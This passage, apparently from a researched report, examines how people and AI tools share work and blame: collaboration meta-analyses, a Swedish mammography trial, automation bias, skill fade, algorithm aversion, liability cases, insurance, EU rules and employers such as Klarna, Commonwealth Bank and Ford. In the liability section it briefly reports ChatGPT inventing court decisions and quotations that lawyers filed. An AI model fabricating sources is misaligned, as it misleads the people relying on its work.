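Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the person and the AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. That figure probably overstates the loss a little, because the researchers used the same noisy results to decide which of the two was better, and one will sometimes have scored higher by luck.

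The same team had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result in that earlier analysis depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. If an employer automates a task because the tool is better at it, the person checking the tool will be worse at the task than the tool is, which is a problem for the compromise.

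In the 2026 analysis, human–AI pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found better results in experiments where people learned how their decisions had turned out and saw the AI's explanations. These are only associations, since experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

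Vaccaro and colleagues relied on the compromise themselves. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say larger independent audits are necessary.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from actual medical practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

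Lång, Josefsson and colleagues compared two groups in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About a tenth of mammograms scored 10, and in earlier studies that tenth included nearly nine in ten of the cancers detected at screening. The second radiologist therefore read the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings.

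Radiologists also had to look at each image before seeing any of the AI's marks, so they couldn't just approve what it had found. But they weren't fully independent of the AI, because they could see its risk score from the start. The marks appeared only for scores of 8 or more. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read the mammograms that got a single reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result.

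The trial compared AI plus one or two radiologists with two radiologists. It didn't report how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on automation bias. It also didn't test the AI alone. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers says the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

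Part of the improvement may also come from finding more slow-growing cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 compared with 262), but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (82 compared with 93), a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total. If screening without AI had found 65 more cancers and the same 93 had still appeared later, the share found at screening would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%. Some of those extra cancers would have become dangerous after the two years, so finding them early is a real benefit, but others might never have caused harm.

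The rule for settling disagreements matters in screening too. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of several workflows, found that using AI to sort mammograms by risk kept cancer detection steady and cut the number of women called back by 11%. When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, detection also stayed about the same, but the effect on callbacks ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came from programmes that called a woman back if either the AI or the radiologist flagged her mammogram. This rule, also used in the laboratory example, leads to more false alarms.

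### The ironies of automation

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how alert people are when they check AI's work, because the AI in them is wrong so often. In the Cologne mammogram study, 30% of the AI's later suggestions were wrong. A clerk checking a refund tool with a 3% error rate would see about 32 correct decisions for every mistake, and could easily stop expecting mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People can't concentrate for long on something that almost never goes wrong. They also lose the skill to do the job by hand, and the situations in which they need it are likely to be unusually difficult. Bainbridge concluded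 that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 shows both problems. On 6 July 2013, its pilots were landing a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in clear weather, but the radio signal that normally guides planes down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying changed the autopilot settings and pulled back the thrust levers, not realising that this would stop the automatic throttle from controlling the plane's speed. The crew expected the system to maintain speed and didn't monitor the speed closely enough themselves. The plane slowed to more than 30 knots below its target and struck a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew relied too heavily on automation they didn't fully understand. It also found that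 the airline's policy had not encouraged pilots to fly by hand, and recommended more manual flying.

The plane's automatic throttle worked as designed, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. Nothing on the plane had broken, unlike on Air France Flight 447, where ice had blocked the sensors. A better throttle of the same design would not have prevented the crash, although a clearer warning might have.

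### How much practice keeps a skill

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn Bainbridge's point about skill into a formula. They consider a worker who is less productive than the AI when it works, but who has to do the job when it fails. The employer chooses what share of the work, h, to route through the worker. Skill fades when the AI does the work successfully without the worker, and grows when the worker is involved and the AI sometimes fails. The two effects balance when:

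h = fading rate ÷ (fading rate + learning rate × AI failure rate)

If the fading and learning rates are equal, the worker has to take part in this much of the work to keep the same skill:

| AI failure rate | Share of work needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% |

So a more reliable AI requires more human practice, but it also gives the employer less reason to pay for that practice, because the worker will rarely have to take over. Singh and colleagues show that an employer whose workers can't move to another firm will cut those workers' involvement as future failures become rarer. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) puts estimates for particular occupations into the formula and gets 92% for radiology, with an AI failure rate of 10%, and 75% for software development, with a rate of 30%.

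These percentages depend on the strong assumption that workers learn little from an AI that rarely fails, because they get little practice at working without it. Singh and colleagues also consider other patterns of learning. If workers learn from every case in which the AI works, the failure rate cancels out of the formula, and if skills fade and grow at equal rates, the answer is 50% however reliable the AI is. A trainee who reads an AI's correct diagnosis probably learns something from it, so the truth may lie between these two assumptions.

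There is some direct evidence that skill fades. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload might also have changed, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed that AI caused the fall. A separate experiment with school students is better evidence of failing to learn a skill than of losing one. Students with unrestricted use of an AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access they did worse than classmates who had never had it.

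An employer can keep its staff in practice and still get most of the benefit of automation. Pilots train for engine failures in simulators, where failures can be common without endangering anyone. Airport security software inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags, to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. A retailer could add some deliberately wrong decisions to the refunds its clerks check, and remove them before any money is paid. In the formula, this would raise the failure rate that clerks experience without raising the real one. The retailer could also use the planted errors to measure its clerks' catch rate.

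### Loosening checks in Utah

Some projects check everything at first and reduce the checks as evidence builds up. In December 2025, Utah began a pilot programme in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system verifies the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals directly to a pharmacy (Fortune, 2026). Physicians' groups objected to the lack of a doctor's oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers only drugs that the patient has already been prescribed, so the task is narrower than prescribing in general. Doctronic limits it to 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

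Accounts differ on how doctors check the AI in Utah's prescription renewal pilot. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing its decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a doctor reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%.

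If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate is probably below 1.2% (three divided by the number of error-free cases). But 250 patients spread over 191 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, which would provide almost no evidence about a mistake that affects only one drug. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would give much better evidence.

The 1.2% also depends on the doctors noticing every error. If they noticed only 39%, as the British readers did with cancers that the AI had missed, finding no errors in 250 renewals would be consistent with an error rate of about 3%. Utah could get a more reliable figure by having doctors decide some of the renewals before they see the AI's decision. This would add the least work at the start, while a doctor is reviewing every case anyway.

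## Forgiveness, blame and liability after a mistake

When an error gets past every check, the employer has to decide whether to keep relying on the clerk or tool that made it, and somebody has to compensate the customer. If people judge machines more harshly than staff, a tool could be the worse choice even with the same error rate. Heinemeier Hansson expects this double standard when he argues that a robot has to be "computer good", but the evidence for it is mixed.

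### Giving up on an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested for it in five studies. In the first, 361 people used application files to forecast how successful business students had been. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus.

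The model beat people in every study, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. This held even for those who had also seen human forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in themselves differed much less, at 2.70 for those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 for those who had seen only their own.

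The model may have put people off because those who watched it saw it miss often, even though it was the better forecaster. A forecast earned a $1 bonus if it came within five percentile points of the truth. Over ten forecasts, the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people, so it missed more than four times in five.

Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol tested whether people forgive a human adviser more easily than a computer. According to Quartz, 160 students made 14 hospital scheduling forecasts with advice from either a computer system or a human specialist, and halfway through they received bad advice. Use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to under 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, so the difference came from how people reacted to the error.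 The students also felt they had more in common with the human adviser.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Half of them read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the rest that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

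weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would have moved up nine pounds for the algorithm and six for people. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. National security professionals, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

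These results conflict less than they seem to, because Logg and colleagues asked people to choose before they had seen the algorithm make any mistakes. People in the control groups of the 2015 studies also tended to prefer the model or had no clear preference. People often start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing them make mistakes.

Employers can reduce that loss. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their changes may make a good forecast slightly worse, but it can still beat the human forecast they would otherwise choose. In another experiment, people relied differently on human and algorithmic advisers after seeing both make mistakes, but evidence that an adviser could learn offset the effect of seeing those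 mistakes. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2024) reports that showing people how accurate each kind of forecast is can remove the effect of feedback on their preferences. A retailer could do the same by publishing the error rates of its staff and its tool side by side.

### Attitudes to current AI

The most recent meta-analyses suggest that any general dislike of AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to AI about 56% of the time. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. But responses to AI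 were more negative in transport and public safety than in business.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If that is right, customers may welcome a tool for returning an unopened item but resent the same tool, however accurate, when a parcel arrives too late for a funeral.

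Results also depend on what an experiment asks people to do. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no systematic preference for human answers when people rated answers to economic questions. But rating an answer has no consequences for the rater. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong preference for human advice when people have to decide whether to follow it.

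Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a different result when people could argue with their adviser. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers had told each adviser which answer to defend. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time.

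| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Followed the AI | Followed the person |
|---|---|---|
| All four right | 90% | 51% |
| Two right | 55% | 45% |

Past errors lowered reliance on the AI by 35 percentage points and reliance on the person by only 6. The questions had two possible answers, so an adviser who was right half the time was no better than a coin toss. Participants were therefore right to lose confidence in the AI, and they should have reacted more to the person's record. Even with the poorer record, the AI persuaded people at least as often as the human adviser did. The human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. This may be why a perfect record helped the human advisers so little.

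People can only lose confidence over errors they find out about. In another of the team's experiments, after an AI had been wrong four times in a row, people still gave up a correct answer on the AI's advice 48% of the time if they hadn't been told the right answers, and 21% of the time if they had. A manager who doesn't learn of the errors may therefore keep trusting a refund tool that regularly pays out too much.

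### How safe a driverless car has to be

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable, for either driverless or human-driven cars. By comparing the two sets of answers, the researchers estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of current traffic risk.

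Waymo reports that its cars' injury crash rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, which would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one. Its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they meet either standard for deaths, which people probably care about most.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan used three studies with 4,566 participants to examine why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. One reason was algorithm aversion, and another was that people consider themselves better drivers than average. Someone who really is twice as safe as the average driver needs a car that is also twice as safe to match their own driving. A sober, careful driver can fairly demand that, but a country that wants fewer crashes should compare the cars with the average driver.

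Waiting for much safer driverless cars can also lead to more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths under different assumptions. In their model, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The case for an early start would be weaker if the first fatal crashes turned the public against the cars for years.

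### Dividing the blame

When a person and a machine share control, the person often gets more of the blame. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver had killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, they blamed the human more.

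*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, by Peng Liu and Yong Du, reports the opposite result. Participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. They were comparing two failures, each with a single cause, whereas participants in the other study divided the blame for a shared failure. A machine may therefore attract more blame than a human when it fails alone, but less when a human could have stepped in.

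Something similar can happen to professionals who use AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged experts who had worked with AI. They trusted the expert less after a failure, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed, so the result is only suggestive.

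Prosecutors have already held a human backup responsible for a crash in which the automated system also failed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and the backup driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

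In August 2025, a civil jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot system. The driver had reached for a dropped phone, and the car had hit and killed a young woman. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

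Some reasons for being harder on machines have nothing to do with prejudice. One is that a single error can reveal a fault in every copy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a refund tool has a fault that makes it get 40% of gift-card refunds wrong, and that it otherwise gets 1% of them wrong. After one wrong gift-card refund, the chance of a fault is:

(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 68%

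The same calculation applies to a clerk, but a clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's cases, so there is much more reason to stop the tool.

This argument works only for errors that a sound system would rarely make. If a sound forecasting model misses 82% of the time and a faulty one 90%, a single miss raises the chance of a fault from 5% to only about 5.5%. People who abandoned the model in the 2015 studies therefore had little reason to do so. Even when an error points to a fault, the best response may be to suspend the tool's work on gift cards and look for the cause, because one repair can fix every copy.

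Another reason is that nobody can deter or punish a machine. The risk of losing a job gives a clerk a motive to be careful that a model lacks. But punishment works mainly against carelessness and dishonesty, and does little to stop an honest person from misreading a date. The companies that make and use the tool do respond to penalties, and they can change how it behaves everywhere. This argument is weaker when companies escape the penalties. A customer who loses $30 is unlikely to sue, and a small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays for a large mistake.

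There is also a risk that nobody will be responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap": the maker of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, and its user can't fully control it. The law can still make someone answer for the machine, as it makes owners answer for their dogs. But people do use machines to avoid blame. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one in which participants punished people less for a bad outcome if those people had delegated the task to a machine. Delegating to another person brought no comparable reduction. In two other experiments, with real donations at stake, participants handed moral decisions to AI more often than to another human.

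The way a company describes its AI can have a similar effect. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had. The label made little difference for most managers. But among the 23% whose organisation charts already listed AI agents, those reviewing the AI employee's work caught about 16% fewer errors and were more likely to ask someone else to double-check it.

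Emma Wiles, who led the research, recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This makes someone accountable, but it can also put the blame on a person with little control over the agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Irlenbusch cites evidence that experienced workers resist algorithms partly because they feel accountable for the results of bad advice. Their reluctance is reasonable if they will be blamed for a tool they cannot inspect or switch off, so an owner needs authority over the tool as well as responsibility for it.

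### Who pays when AI is wrong

Courts have mostly put the cost on whoever used the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger, Jake Moffatt, had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was to buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and treated the wrong answer like any other misleading information on the company's website. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

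The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. Its reasoning is ordinary, though, because a company would also have been liable if an employee had carelessly given the same answer. Moffatt's case therefore shows that a company can't escape the usual standard by using a machine, not that the law holds machines to a stricter one.

Courts have treated lawyers similarly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted, and then defended, court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide involving material invented by AI.

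In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in one brief were fabricated. It awarded nothing to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. The person who signs a document is responsible for its errors, but others who could have caught them may lose out too.

Software contracts often limit the losses an employer can recover from an AI supplier, commonly to the fees paid over a year. If a retailer pays $7,000 a year for a refund tool and a fault costs it $100,000, that limit leaves the retailer with $93,000 of the loss. The limit is therefore as relevant to the purchase as the tool's error rate.

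### Insurance

Businesses normally insure against mistakes by their staff, but some insurers have begun to exclude mistakes by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would remove claims arising from almost any use of AI from policies covering directors and professional services. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so a company has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered.

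Correlated errors help explain the insurers' caution. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that led to thousands of claims at once. Insurers spread risk over many customers on the assumption that they are unlikely to have losses in the same year. That assumption can fail if the customers all use the same model.

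Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy covers losses from the decline in accuracy, but the employer still bears the cost of the original 5% of wrong answers. Someone must also measure the tool's accuracy before the cover begins.

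### Human oversight and product liability in the EU

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. The rule clearly covers refusing a loan but probably not refusing a $30 refund.

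Having a person sign off on a decision does not always exempt it from the EU's rule on solely automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The act also specifically lists automation bias among the things overseers should be aware of. Employers who use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

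The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton objected in 2022, while the act was still a proposal, that such rules wrongly imply that the human is right whenever a person and a machine disagree. It suggested other ways to settle disagreements, such as ordering a biopsy if either the doctor or the machine suspects skin cancer. The act doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that overseers be able to override a system, but it can't guarantee that they will catch the system's errors.

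The EU's new product liability directive changes who pays when a product injures someone. Member states have to apply it to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise later from software updates under their control.

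The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It would apply to a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, but not to a chatbot that quotes the wrong fare. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so customers with financial losses mostly have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

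### When liability changes the choice

Suppose that staff and a tool each let through errors on 1% of cases, and that the work costs $4.00 a case with staff and $0.20 with the tool. The employer's insurance covers claims over staff mistakes but excludes AI. The tool then adds this uninsured cost:

uninsured cost per case = share missed × chance that a missed error leads to a claim × size of the claim

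If one missed error in a thousand leads to a $20,000 claim, the extra cost is 20 cents a case, and the tool is still far cheaper. If the same share leads to $500,000 claims, as might happen with medical decisions, the extra cost is $5.00 a case, and staff are cheaper. The two options cost the same at $380,000 a claim. A small firm might choose staff even when claims are well below that amount, because a single uninsured claim could bankrupt it.

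Liability can also be a reason to automate. A taxi company that employs drivers usually has to pay for the crashes they cause. If it bought driverless rides from a supplier that accepted full liability, the supplier would pay instead, even if the cars crashed just as often. The supplier would include expected claims in its price, but it could spread them over many more miles than a small taxi company drives.

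## What happened when employers replaced staff with AI

Several large employers have chosen between AI tools and staff, and some have publicly changed their minds. Their experience is only a rough test of the case for automating, because companies often publish how many calls or questions a tool handled but rarely how many it got wrong, or how many the staff got wrong before.

### Klarna's customer service

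Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant based on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. According to company figures reported in *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

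Klarna also compared the assistant with its human agents, and few employers publish such comparisons. Enquiries took under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as they were with people. But the assistant probably got the easier questions. If people with easy questions are easier to please, equal satisfaction could mean the assistant did worse on those questions than a person would have.

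Later in 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results. Fortune (2024) reports that he did this to show that AI could eventually replace all jobs. In 2025 he acknowledged that Klarna had gone too far in cutting the cost of customer service, and the company began a trial of new remote human agents so that customers could always reach a person. According to CX Dive, the analyst Kate Leggett said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna replied that the assistant had not reduced customer satisfaction.

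Both accounts could be true. If 5% of customers have a complicated problem and the share of them who leave satisfied falls from 80% to 40%, overall satisfaction drops by only two percentage points. A gain of about two points among the other customers would leave the overall figure unchanged.

Klarna added people for customers whom the assistant served badly and kept the assistant for the rest. The assistant went on to do more work, although many news reports call the change a reversal. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Siemiatkowski's plan as a choice between basic support from AI and a premium service with human staff.

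The company as a whole has also stayed smaller. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that Klarna had 5,527 employees in 2022 and 2,907 in 2025. Klarna stopped hiring, used AI to cover for people who left and raised average pay by nearly 60%. Siemiatkowski expects to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). If the workforce shrinks steadily from 3,000 to 2,000 over four years, about 2,000 people will leave at that rate, so Klarna could replace half of them and still reach its target. This is a much safer way to automate than a mass layoff, because if the AI performs poorly, the company can replace more of the people who leave.

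Klarna is the best example here of replacement that lasted. Its revenue reached a record $903 million in the third quarter of 2025, with about half the staff it had in 2022. But the headcount covers every department, and a hiring freeze shrinks a company with or without AI. The figures are good evidence that Klarna can operate with fewer people, but much weaker evidence that its AI assistant makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

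### 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when necessary. A month later the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs, because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

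The staff's union disagreed. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members describe rising call numbers, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

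The bank's own figures should have raised doubts. If 45 people had been handling those 2,000 calls a week, each would have taken about 44 in a 38-hour week. That is more than 50 minutes per call, which is very long for a general enquiry line. The bank's contact centre also takes about 50,000 calls a day, so the claimed fall was less than 1% of its calls, and ordinary growth in demand could easily outweigh it.

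The bank and the union argued about how many calls came in, not how many the bot got wrong. So the case provides little evidence for automating because people make mistakes, or for keeping people because AI does. The managers' forecast was wrong, and a more accurate bot would not have prevented that. An employer can avoid the same mistake by measuring, before it cuts jobs, how much work remains for staff over a period that includes the busy months.

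The bank has automated more since then. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that handles more than two million conversations a month and sorts them by type. A bot answers simple questions, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers who seem vulnerable go to a member of staff, who gets a summary from the AI. The bank says that in May 2026 the system resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations without the customer having to leave the messaging channel. The figure counts conversations that ended in the channel, and some of those customers may still have received a wrong answer.

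The bank also did not promise to keep jobs in general. HRD's *CBA* quotes a report from February 2026 in which the bank expects that some roles "will no longer be required". The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that in November the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and to moving work abroad.

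### Ford's experienced engineers

Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford took on the 350 over three years, including people from its suppliers as well as former employees. GoAuto adds that Ford promoted some of them from within, and Ford (2026) gives the number as roughly 300. Well under 350 engineers therefore came back to do work that AI had taken over, although news spread in June 2026 that Ford had rehired 350 because AI had failed at quality control. Ford has not published the number who came back to such work.

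Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could build their knowledge into its automated systems.

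This is an example of Polanyi's paradox in car manufacturing. Design requirements contain only what somebody wrote down, but an engineer may also remember that a similar bracket cracked on a model from fifteen years ago. The veterans now train younger engineers, reprogram the AI tools and run compulsory weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before it reaches a factory.

Ford kept AI for a different kind of checking, in which more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants inspect things like hose and electrical connections. When the software detects a fault, it alerts the operator, who can correct it before the part moves down the line. Checking a hose connection is a well-understood task, and the operator can confirm the result by looking, but it is much harder to check whether a new design will hold up for ten years.

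Ford's quality ranking in JD Power's survey of problems in new cars rose from 15th among mainstream brands in 2023 to first in 2026, and its cars had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles in 2026 than in 2025. But Ford made many other changes in those years. It put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one organisation, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in that part of the company and tested its software far more heavily. Its infotainment systems improved most, which Ford credits to better software. JD Power (2026) also found that new cars had improved across the industry.

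Recall figures take longer to reflect changes, because recalls often involve cars designed years earlier. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. The company says these costs are falling, but it can't say when the number of recalls will start to fall.

The case supports the second argument's point about experience, since the veterans can foresee failures that the written requirements don't cover. It doesn't show how often the AI tools missed faults or how often the engineers do. In explaining its improved ranking, Ford mentions the engineers and the cameras but not any failure of AI.

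### IBM's HR questions

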